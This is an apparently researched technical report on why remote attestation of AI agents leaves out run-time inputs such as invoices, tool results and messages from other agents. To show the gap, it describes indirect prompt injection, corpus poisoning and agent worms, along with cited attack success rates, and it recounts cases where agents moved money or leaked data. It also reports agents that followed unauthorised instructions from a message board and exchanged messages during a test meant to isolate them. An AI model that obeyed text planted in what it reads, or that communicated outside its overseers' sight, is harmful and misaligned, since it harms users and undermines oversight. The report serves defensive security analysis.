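# Unmeasured Inputs to Attested AI Agents: Tool Outputs, Retrieved Documents and Messages from Other Agents

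## What does attesting an AI agent prove, and which inputs does it leave out?

Remote attestation lets a machine give a distant party signed evidence of the software and configuration it runs. People use it when they have to rely on computers they do not own. A hospital, for example, may want this evidence before it sends patient records to another institution's server. In 2026 several groups proposed extending remote attestation to AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and acts by calling other software. If this works, a bank or a customer can check which model, instructions and code an agent uses before granting its request.

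An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads while it works, such as web pages, invoices and replies from other software. Attestation in its usual form covers none of these inputs.

### Remote attestation step by step

The common vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334. Three of the seven roles it defines matter here. The attester is the machine in question, and it produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by letting a payment through. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

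The procedure begins with measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic digest of a component, a short string that a hash function computes from a file and that changes if a single byte of the file changes. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the next piece of software before running it, that piece measures the one after it, and so on up. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the version built on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that accumulates the digests in registers. Software cannot set such a register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

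new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every component loaded and on their order.

Next the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number. The chip uses a key it holds to sign the register values together with the nonce, and this signed statement is the evidence. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the values after the verifier sent the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values themselves may be much older, dating from start-up.

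The verifier then checks the signature, which it can trace to the hardware's manufacturer. It also compares each measurement with a reference value, the digest it expects for an approved component. The two must usually match exactly, though RFC 9334 also allows looser tests, such as a range or a list of acceptable values. The relying party gets the result and decides what to do with it.

Sokolov tested the whole sequence on a small scale, with one register holding a stand-in digest for the AI model. Evidence of a good state with a fresh nonce passed. When the model's register held a different digest, the evidence was correctly signed but failed the comparison. An old statement replayed against a new nonce failed the freshness check. Because the chip was an emulator, the experiment demonstrates the protocol but provides no hardware guarantee.

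A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that runs code out of the host's reach and can produce evidence about that code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the available kinds: Intel's SGX encloses part of a program, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to a graphics processor's memory. A cloud company that rents out such a machine cannot secretly read or alter what runs inside, although timing and other side channels may still leak information.

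Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it works well. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a TEE to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a published safety filter. When they altered a line of the filter's code, the measurement failed to match in all ten trials. But the unaltered filter caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples.

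### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, makes it an agent. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: its instructions, the user's request and everything read so far. The model then proposes a tool call, a structured request to run a piece of software such as a web search or a bank transfer. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

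An agent's context can grow a great deal as it works. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. By the end of that turn, the developer's instructions may be a small fraction of what the model is reading.

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills runs in a TEE. The company's bank, the relying party, releases no money until the agent's evidence has passed verification. The agent opens a supplier's PDF invoice, which gives the amount, 4,800 euros, and the account number. The company keeps its money in Swiss francs, so the agent calls an exchange-rate tool. The tool returns a rate of 0.94 francs to the euro, which makes the payment 4,512 francs. A procurement agent, a second AI agent that tracks the company's orders, then sends a message confirming that the goods have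 arrived. The paying agent orders the transfer.

### What the verifier can check in advance

Four parts of this agent exist before the run starts: the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the scaffold code, and the pinned tools (those whose version the developer has fixed). Each is a file with settled contents, so the company can compute its digest ahead of time and give it to the bank's verifier as a reference value.

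*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for guarding agents that take requests from other organisations. Just before an agent's model runs, ATI checks that the model is the approved one, that the pinned tool (a web search) still has its approved module and function name, and that the SHA-256 digest of the system prompt matches the approved digest. Any mismatch stops the request. In tests with five models, all attacks that swapped the model or edited the system prompt failed when the check was in place. Without it, none of the model-swapping attacks and 27 per cent of the prompt-editing attacks failed.

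Those figures come from a code-level simulation. The organisations all run in one process, and the checks are comparisons within it, without signatures or security hardware, so a remote party receives nothing it could verify. Nguyen and Husain have separately released a package that does use signed reports, but the calling agent's own host generates them and could falsify them if compromised. The tool check is also weaker than a digest, because a function's body can change while its name stays the same. ATI is a useful guide to what to measure, but it provides little evidence that remote attestation of agents works against a dishonest operator.

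Other proposals add similar items. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) pairs an agent's certificate with a digest of its skills manifest, the declared list of what the agent can do. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a draft from Huawei, suggests standard claims about the integrity of model parameters, the provenance of training data and the limits on data access while the agent works. The claim about data access comes closest to covering what the agent reads, but it only establishes which databases the agent may open, and those databases can contain anything.

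Real deployments often fall short of the full list. Jin and colleagues sent every model call to outside services, including the agent's own calls, which went to GPT-5.1, so their evidence could show which services the code contacts but could not include the weights. They also deliberately left the developer's own agent unmeasured to keep it secret, and measured the filter and the wrapper around it. From here on, we assume the best case, in which the hardware is genuine and all four parts are measured.

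### Three inputs that arrive too late

*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, makes this distinction under two separate headings. Under one, the developer pins the model versions and prompts that shape behaviour. Under the other, the agent should treat tool results, documents, web pages and stored memories as data that may come from anyone. Forough and colleagues list similar inputs to the context: user messages, retrieved documents, tool responses and messages between agents.

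This report covers three of these, and the invoice run contains one of each. The PDF, a retrieved document, determines who gets the money. The exchange rate, a tool output, determines how much leaves the account; a reply of 9.4 instead of 0.94 would turn 4,512 francs into 45,120. The procurement agent's note, a message from a peer agent, determines whether the payment happens. None of the three is among the measured components, so each is an unmeasured input.

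The bank can check the system prompt's digest against a reference value because the company wrote and approved the prompt months ago. An invoice PDF can be hashed too, but the supplier wrote it last night, so nobody can hold a reference value to compare its digest with.

The exchange-rate tool's code may well be on the approved list, but measuring that code establishes only how the tool fetches a rate, not what rate it returns. In one of ATI's test attacks, the attacker replaces the web-search tool with a poisoned version, and the check stops the attack every time. The same check passes if the attacker leaves the tool alone and poisons a page that the tool will find.

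The user's request also arrives at run time. It is less of a worry because the user knows what it said, and a verifier who knows the request can compare it with a digest in the evidence, as in Jin and colleagues' design.

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so content from any of the three inputs can outlast the run that brought it in. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), which covers continuously running agents, lists memory facts and files as durable content that a model may later read, alongside temporary content such as the current session's tool results. Suppose the paying agent saves the supplier's account number from a forged invoice. Next month it may pay from that note without opening a PDF, and someone who examined only that month's documents would find nothing wrong. One could take a digest of the memory when a session starts, but the memory changes with use, so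 the verifier would again have no expected value to compare it with.

### The gap, stated formally

Write M for the measured parts together: weights, system prompt, scaffold and pinned tools. Let cₜ be the context at step t. The model does not compute a single fixed answer; it draws its next action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on M and on the context:

aₜ ~ π_M( · | cₜ)

The scaffold then appends the action and the reply rₜ that comes back from outside:

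cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ‖ aₜ ‖ rₜ

The evidence, for a nonce n and a signing key k, is

E = Sign_k(H(M), n)

The context c appears in the first two lines but not in the third. Two runs of the same agent with different contexts, c and c′, therefore produce the same signed statement for a given nonce. Some signature schemes mix in random numbers, so the bits may differ, but the differences carry no information about the context. No test the verifier applies to E can tell the runs apart better than chance, even though the distributions π_M( · | c) and π_M( · | c′) may overlap very little.

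In the invoice example, let c contain the genuine PDF and let c′ contain a copy in which someone has changed only the account number. The agent almost certainly pays the supplier when given c and the owner of the other account when given c′. The weights, prompt, scaffold, tool code and evidence are the same in both cases, and the bank's verifier approves both transfers.

The evidence therefore fixes the function π_M but not its input. A bank that has tested the approved agent knows how it tends to behave on similar invoices, and attestation assures the bank that it is dealing with the same agent. Measured code can also rule out some actions. If the scaffold refuses every transfer above 10,000 francs, no PDF or exchange rate can cause a transfer of 45,120 francs, and the bank can know this from the evidence alone. Within the limits set by the measured code, though, the agent could take any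 action that some context would lead the model to take.

Attesting more often does not show what an agent has read. Mihalcea (2026) notes in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that an agent's configuration can change more often than its program, and asks for fresh evidence of its enabled capabilities, policy configuration and runtime permissions just before a high-impact operation, such as starting a payment. This catches changes made to the agent's settings since the connection opened. But reading a PDF changes none of those settings, so evidence taken a second before the payment has the same measurements as evidence taken before the agent opened the file. The evidence has room for data chosen by the application, so a designer could instead have the scaffold include a digest of the context, but that is a different scheme with its own limits.

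The formal statement also holds for conventional software. An invoice program pays the wrong account if the PDF has the wrong number in it, and attesting the program would not reveal the error. But the input can change more of what an agent does. Forough and colleagues observe that in an ordinary service the logic is code, separate from the data it processes, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next from the content of its context. The invoice program can only take a number out of a field. An agent reads the whole document, and a sentence in it may lead the agent to skip the procurement check or, if it has a tool for sending mail, to send the company's supplier list to a stranger. Text planted for such a purpose is an indirect prompt injection. ATI's checks make no difference to these attacks. Nguyen and Husain found that 52 per cent of them failed both with and without the attestation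 check.

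## How far can an unmeasured input change what an attested agent does?

An unmeasured input can make an agent do almost anything its tools and measured code allow. An attacker's success rate depends on the model, the task and the number of attempts. The best models of 2026 resist planted instructions far better than those of a year earlier, though none resists every attack. False or one-sided information can also mislead an agent, even without planted instructions.

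### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

In ordinary software a programmer can keep commands and data apart. For example, the programmer can write the command for looking up a customer in a database in advance, with a blank for the name. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if someone has typed a command there.

A language model has no such blank. It computes its next output from the whole context, which reaches it as one long sequence. The scaffold marks which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority, but training only makes this behaviour likely. The function π_M from earlier still takes the whole context c as its input, so a sentence in a PDF can change the probability of a bank transfer.

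The paying agent couldn't ignore the invoice, since it needs the amount and the account number. If the invoice PDF also contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the model has to work out from the wording and position that it should use the numbers and disregard the sentence. An indirect prompt injection succeeds when the model gets this wrong. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that this isn't a problem one can solve once and then move on from.

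### False facts and selective facts

Most of the research is on planted instructions, but an outsider can also steer an agent with false facts. If the paying agent receives a wrong exchange rate, it still follows the company's instructions but pays the wrong amount.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in a commercial assistant that IBM Research tested in 2025. The assistant reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. Outsiders with no right to change a project's code could file a report. The assistant compared the error messages in the report with the actual code, and when the two disagreed it often relied on the report, so an invented error could influence the repair. The testers combined false errors with planted instructions and give no success rate, so the case does not show how often false facts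 alone would work.

The assistant started only when a project owner tagged the report, and the developers took the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. But the testers could plant text that the assistant read and the owner could not see. They also got the assistant to run their commands on the machine hosting it. Measurements taken when that machine started would still have matched their reference values after the testers gained control.

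A search tool can mislead an agent through its selection of documents, even if they contain no false statements. Suppose a company asks an agent to decide whether to keep a supplier, and the company's files hold ten delivery reports that praise the supplier and ten that complain. The agent will probably renew the contract if the tool returns five favourable reports, and cancel it if the tool returns five complaints. All the reports are genuine, so a filter for planted instructions would find nothing, and anyone who checked the facts would confirm them.

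The attack rates below cover only attacks that use planted instructions. A model with an attack rate of zero could still pay the wrong amount because of a false exchange rate, or drop a good supplier because of one-sided search results, and its attestation evidence would pass verification in both cases.

### How often planted instructions succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. It covered 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a graphical interface. In each, an agent performed a routine task while a participant controlled some of the text it would read, such as part of an email or a web page. The participant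 tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also had to get it to hide what had happened in its final reply.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Because participants changed only what the agent read, all 8,648 compromised runs would have passed verification if the agents had been attested.

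Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because participants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack these advantages. The percentages also don't measure how often attacks happen in practice. An attacker may try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a low success rate per attempt is only limited reassurance.

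The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, gives results for repeated attempts on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic selected because they worked across several models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent for the related GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so that difference doesn't favour Anthropic.

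These figures also reveal something about how the successes are distributed. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, so the formula predicts about 38 per cent for 15 attempts. The measured figure was 20.0 per cent, probably because attempts succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail on others. A bank that wants to know how an agent handles invoices therefore can't rely on an average over coding, web browsing and email.

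OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the company's newest model. Astra's rate within 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent, against 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark contained 1,810 attacks and was evidently harder than Anthropic's version, in which Sol's rate was 20.0 per cent, so we can't compare Astra's 8.5 per cent with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. That result is weaker evidence, because OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra's resistance and to test it.

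Attestation is useful here because the bank can use evidence that covers the weights to identify the model it is dealing with. A bank would have good reason to treat a model with a rate of 2.0 per cent differently from one with a rate of 43.9 per cent.

### The setting and the safeguards

Anthropic also tested its models in separate settings against attackers who had refined their methods through earlier attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting. The numbers in brackets show how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

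| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the first two settings and ten in the browser. Opus 5 resisted the attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in every setting, but the number of attempts still mattered a lot. In coding, about one in 180 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, which was enough for attackers to break 13 of the 40 scenarios.

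A model that resists attacks well in one test may not resist them as well in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had a success rate of only 2.6 per cent within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeded in the browser test without safeguards.

The safeguards are software outside the model. Probes inspect tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction, and in the browser test Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Together they stopped every attack on Opus 5, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the attack success rate is zero. When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, a common statistical rule puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on that rate at about 3/n. For 129 scenarios the limit is about 2.3 per cent, and it applies only if they are typical of what the agent will meet.

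A verifier who wants to rely on the last column also needs reference values for the safeguards, because the same weights without the safeguards produce the results in the middle column.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Earlier defences against planted instructions looked equally good. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had generally tested against fixed collections of known attacks, or automated searches that took no account of the defence.

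Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence. They used automated methods that propose an attack, score its result and improve the attack, and held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks' success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

The difference was large for two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as documents and tool results, so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

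The 2026 figures partly escape this criticism. Anthropic cites the study and now tests with attackers that learn from their failures, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But the attacker in the coding test had learned on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, and one that studied Opus 5 itself might do better. When Anthropic published the card, it was still preparing its public bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the newest model directly.

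The trend still looks real. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attack on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards, rising to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Five months later, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one scenario out of 14, or 7 per cent, after 200 attempts at each. The tests may have changed, so the exact ratio means little. But Opus 5 also resisted every kind of attacker Anthropic used better than Opus 4.8 did, which a flaw in one test could hardly explain.

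### Retrieved documents in practice

Attackers can easily use documents because many systems accept text from strangers. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a single malicious email make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. The email changed nothing that attestation measures, so an attested Copilot would have passed attestation before and after reading it.

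Bank transfers can also carry text. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a weakness that their security company, Blue41, found at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent two cents to an account and put text for the assistant in the payment's description. When the account holder later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a phishing message posing as the bank's request to log in again.

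The bank's existing filters missed the text because, as Blue41 explains, it looked like ordinary transaction data when read on its own. This was a controlled demonstration, and the bank has since fixed the weakness. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in arguing that filters are not enough, but the demonstration supports its claim in this case. The assistant would have passed attestation here too, since it was running the bank's own unaltered software.

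In May 2026, a message on the social network X led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry attributes the loss to weak wallet permissions and weak controls on prompts. Evidence about the agents' software would have passed verification, because the attacker only sent a message. But a limit on transfers in the measured code could have reduced the loss, and a relying party could have checked for such a limit beforehand.

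An attacker can also plant false facts in a collection that an agent searches, which researchers call corpus poisoning. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024), the best-known early study, added five false texts per target question to a collection of millions, and the model then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. So few texts can be enough because the search passes the model only the handful of documents that best match the question, and the attacker only needs to get false texts into that handful. The models in that study are now several generations old, and the 90 per cent figure may not hold for current ones. But the improvements measured on Opus 5 and Astra concern planted instructions, and a model that ignores every planted instruction could still base its answer on a well-written false document. This attack would also pass attestation, because it doesn't alter the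 search software or the model.

In April 2026 Google published a scan for planted text in Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each cover two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, requests to keep AI systems away from a site, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files.

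Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections in the February 2026 snapshot than in the one from November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the base could be very small. It also judged the attempts unsophisticated, and many appeared to be experiments by individual site owners. The scan would have missed injections with unusual wording and left out most social media, and by design it covered none of the private emails or payment records involved in the EchoLeak and bunq cases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

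### Messages from other agents

A peer agent can pass on any of these influences. In one of the competition scenarios, a successful attack made an email assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A second agent that relied on that summary would miss the deadline, even though both agents were running approved software and the summary contained no planted instruction and perhaps no false statement.

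To test how its models respond to instructions from other agents, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task on a machine with a simulated message board but no internet connection. Messages on the board encouraged the agent to do things the user hadn't authorised, such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of the runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27 per cent and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 per cent doesn't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use. Sol's weights and code were the same whether or not it followed the instructions, so attestation could not have distinguished between those runs.

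The question also arises outside simulations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had exchanged many unauthorised messages during a test that was supposed to isolate them from one another.

Planted text can also spread if an agent that follows it copies it into its own messages. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 work by Cohen and colleagues on "worms" that spread this way through networks of agents. In a simple model, each compromised agent sends the text to m other agents, and each of those follows it and passes it on with probability p. Each compromised agent then compromises mp others on average, so the text can keep spreading only if mp is greater than 1. That takes three recipients per agent at p = 0.5, but more than 500 at p = 0.002. Real agents differ and may read the same message repeatedly, so these thresholds are rough, but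 they suggest that better resistance could stop some outbreaks entirely, as well as making each attack less likely to succeed.

OpenAI's measurements don't cover the common case of communication between agents that work for the same user within the same Codex system, although OpenAI had noticed such communication in internal testing. The procurement agent and the paying agent are in a similar position, since both work for the same company and the paying agent has good reason to read what the procurement agent sends.

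## How did earlier attestation research deal with run-time inputs?

The problem of unmeasured inputs is much older than AI agents. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes programs and configuration files when the operating system loads them. In *PRIMA*, an extension of IMA, Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar (2006) argued that these measurements do not capture what a program does later, such as using untrusted data from the network.

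Matching measurements can mislead a verifier in two ways. An input may exploit an undiscovered flaw in an approved program. The stored data may also have changed. An attacker could start a bank's server with unapproved software, edit the customer database, and restart the server with the approved software. Every measurement would then match, even though the database contains false data. The paying agent has the same weakness if it saves an account number from a forged invoice.

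Load-time measurement can also lead a verifier to reject a sound machine. If the verifier finds one unknown program, it has to assume the machine is compromised, even if that program cannot affect the application it is checking. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that a verifier needs information about which programs can pass data to which others.

### BIND: evidence attached to data

A year earlier, Shi, Perrig and Van Doorn, in *BIND*, had attached evidence to each piece of data a program produces. The programmer marks the beginning and end of a critical piece of code, which they call a process. Each time the process runs, BIND does the following:

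1. It checks the authenticator on each input, which is a signature covering the data and a hash of the code that produced them. If the signature is invalid or the code is not approved, the run stops.
2. It hashes the process's code together with the memory addresses of the inputs, so that the process cannot misreport which data it used.
3. It isolates the process, so that even a compromised operating system cannot alter it, and lets it run.
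4. It signs the output together with the hash from step 2. This signature is the output's own authenticator, and travels with it.

In symbols, the new authenticator is

Sign_k(output, h), where h = H(input addresses ‖ code)

Every process checks its inputs before running, so a verifier can verify the whole chain of processes by checking only the last signature. This takes no longer for a chain of fifty steps than for a single step.

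The chain has to start somewhere, so Shi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of data. Primitive data enter the system from outside, for example when a person types a command. Derived data are the output of a process. They then define genuine data inductively. A piece of data is genuine if

- it is primitive and genuine, or
- it is derived by running a genuine process on genuine inputs.

The first condition does not define genuine primitive data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on the application and that BIND alone cannot enforce it. They suggest three additional mechanisms. The process can run a semantic check, such as testing whether a table of numbers is well formed. A trusted authority can sign a certificate for the data, as in secure versions of DNS. A trusted path can show that data entered by a person came from an authenticated user.

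The supplier's PDF is primitive data for the paying agent. A semantic check could reject an account number with a missing digit, but it would accept a thief's account number that was well formed. A certificate would require the supplier, or someone the company trusts, to sign the invoice. A trusted path would help if a clerk typed in the amount, though it would establish only who typed it.

BIND also leaves the network and storage between processes unprotected. An attacker there cannot forge an authenticator but can replay an old exchange rate with its valid authenticator, or substitute one authentic document for another. BIND leaves these attacks to the receiving process, which can check timestamps, sequence numbers and tags that identify the data's purpose.

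A harmful input can also exploit a bug in the attested code itself. Attestation researchers have argued that a process is small, so it should have few bugs and someone might even prove that it has none. That argument fails for an agent whose critical code includes a language model, because nobody can inspect billions of weights and prove that no sentence will make the model misbehave.

Jaeger and colleagues raised three further questions about BIND. They asked whether the critical code and its inputs would grow to include nearly the whole application. They also asked how BIND would catch implicit flows, in which data affect which branch a program takes, and so its result, without being copied into that result. Finally, they asked what a trusted program should do with inputs known to be untrustworthy. This last question matters most for the paying agent, which has to read documents from outsiders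 to do its job.

### What to do with an untrusted input

Several security models already answered that question. They assign each program and piece of data an integrity level, which reflects how far its origin is trusted. In *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer describe three of these models, formally or in outline, and add a fourth. In their notation, flow(a, b) means that program a can write something that program b reads, and int(a) is the integrity level of a.

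The Biba model forbids the input:

flow(a, b) ⇒ int(a) ≥ int(b)

A program may receive information only from programs at its own level or higher. Under this rule, the paying agent could not open the supplier's PDF unless the company trusted the supplier as much as its own software.

The low-water-mark model lets a program read the input but lowers the program's integrity level to that of the least trusted input it has read. The agent could open the supplier's PDF, but a bank would then have to treat the agent's payment order as if the supplier had written it.

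The Clark-Wilson model lets a trusted program read less trusted input without losing its own integrity level, provided that the program either discards the input or upgrades it by checking or cleaning it until it deserves more trust. Every interface that receives data must do this, and developers must formally verify the program, which few ever managed.

CW-Lite, the model that Shankar and colleagues proposed, drops the formal verification and requires a filter only where untrusted data can actually arrive. If I is an interface of program b, the rule is

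flow(a, b, I) and not filter(b, I) ⇒ int(a) ≥ int(b)

In words, anything that reaches a program without passing through a filter must come from a source at least as trusted as the program.

This suits ordinary servers, which usually accept untrusted input through only a few interfaces. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely, has to accept requests from the internet, but only an administrator should be able to change its configuration file. If an ordinary user can get a scheduled job to rewrite that file, untrusted data reach an interface with no filter. Shankar and colleagues used an automated tool to find several such routes in the default security policies for OpenSSH and vsftpd, a file-transfer server.

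CW-Lite establishes that a filter is present, but not that it works. That is a tolerable weakness for a login request, which has a fixed format that code can check. An invoice is harder to check. Code can compare its account number with a list of approved suppliers, but nobody has written a filter that accepts every honest paragraph and rejects every paragraph that would mislead a model. Nasr and colleagues easily broke most of the published defences they examined, which suggests that such a filter is far off.

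### What PRIMA lets a remote party verify

PRIMA turns CW-Lite into something that a distant verifier can check. It relies on SELinux, a part of Linux that enforces rules on which programs may read and write what. SELinux runs each program under a label, and Jaeger and colleagues call the labelled program a subject. They set six requirements:

1. The remote party trusts every subject on the list of trusted subjects.
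2. All code and fixed data loaded for those subjects match known, trusted hashes.
3. Information reaches a trusted subject only from other trusted subjects.
4. A trusted procedure checks the stored data at start-up, and the check succeeds.
5. The remote party trusts certain subjects to filter their own untrusted inputs.
6. Those filtering subjects are active only while the filtering code runs.

The first three correspond to Biba. The last three add Clark-Wilson's start-up check and CW-Lite's exception for filtered inputs.

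When the machine starts, PRIMA measures the SELinux rules and the list of trusted subjects. It then measures each program loaded for a trusted subject, together with its label, so the remote party knows which program runs under which permissions. The remote party uses the rules to draw a graph with an arrow from one subject to another wherever the second can read what the first can write. Every arrow into a trusted subject must start at another trusted subject or pass through a filter.

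The remote party can do all this without seeing any inputs. If the rules let untrusted programs write to a trusted one only through a filter, no later input can arrive by another route. For example, OpenSSH reads temporary files that contain data from local users. If the rules let the server's ordinary code open them, the remote party rejects the machine because that route is unfiltered. If only the filtering code may open them, that route passes the check, whatever the files contain.

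PRIMA supplies the hash of the program that contains the filter, but the remote party, or an expert it trusts, has to judge whether that code discards or upgrades every bad input. The prototype was also incomplete, since Linux did not yet measure the list of trusted subjects at start-up.

In the invoice example, a bank could use this approach to confirm that a payment order always passes through code that checks the account number against a list. But the arrows in PRIMA's graph connect whole programs, and the agent's instructions and the supplier's PDF are both inside one program, in the model's context. More recent systems for agents therefore label individual pieces of data.

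### Attesting what happened during a run

Other researchers tried to measure a program's execution, mainly on embedded devices, the small computers inside machines such as medical pumps. An attacker can subvert such a device, without changing its code, by sending an input too long for the memory reserved for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction to run next.

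Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, detected this by hashing the path that execution takes through the program. They divided the program into blocks and updated a running hash at each branch:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

Here Nᵢ identifies the block that execution is leaving. The verifier precomputes the hashes of the legitimate paths and compares the device's signed result with them. Each extra pass through a loop would otherwise produce a new hash, so C-FLAT hashes loops separately and reports how many times each path through them ran.

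The C-FLAT paper reports a test on syringe pump software of about 13,000 instructions. The final path hash was the same however much fluid the pump dispensed, and only the loop counts varied with the amount. The paper does not cover attacks that alter data without changing the path.

In *OAT*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2018) covered some of those attacks. They also objected that even small programs have too many possible paths for a list of precomputed hashes to include them all. OAT instead sends a compact trace that the verifier can follow through the program. It also checks that each critical variable, when the program uses it, still holds the value the program last stored there. On average this slowed the test programs by 2.7 per cent.

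The main example in the OAT paper is a robotic arm with a sensor that an attacker controls. The sensor sends an over-long reading that overwrites the command that sets where the arm moves. OAT detects this because the program never stored the new value. A false reading of the normal length would pass the same check, though, because the program would store it and use it unchanged.

*DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021) logs a program's inputs as well as its path. It treats any value read from memory outside the program's current stack, the working area that holds its local variables, as a data input, including everything that arrives from sensors or the network. A verifier with the code, the path and the inputs can re-run the operation and examine every intermediate value. In one example, a bad input overwrites the setting that switches on a medicine pump. The program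 follows its normal path but the patient gets no medicine, and the verifier can detect the corruption by re-running the operation.

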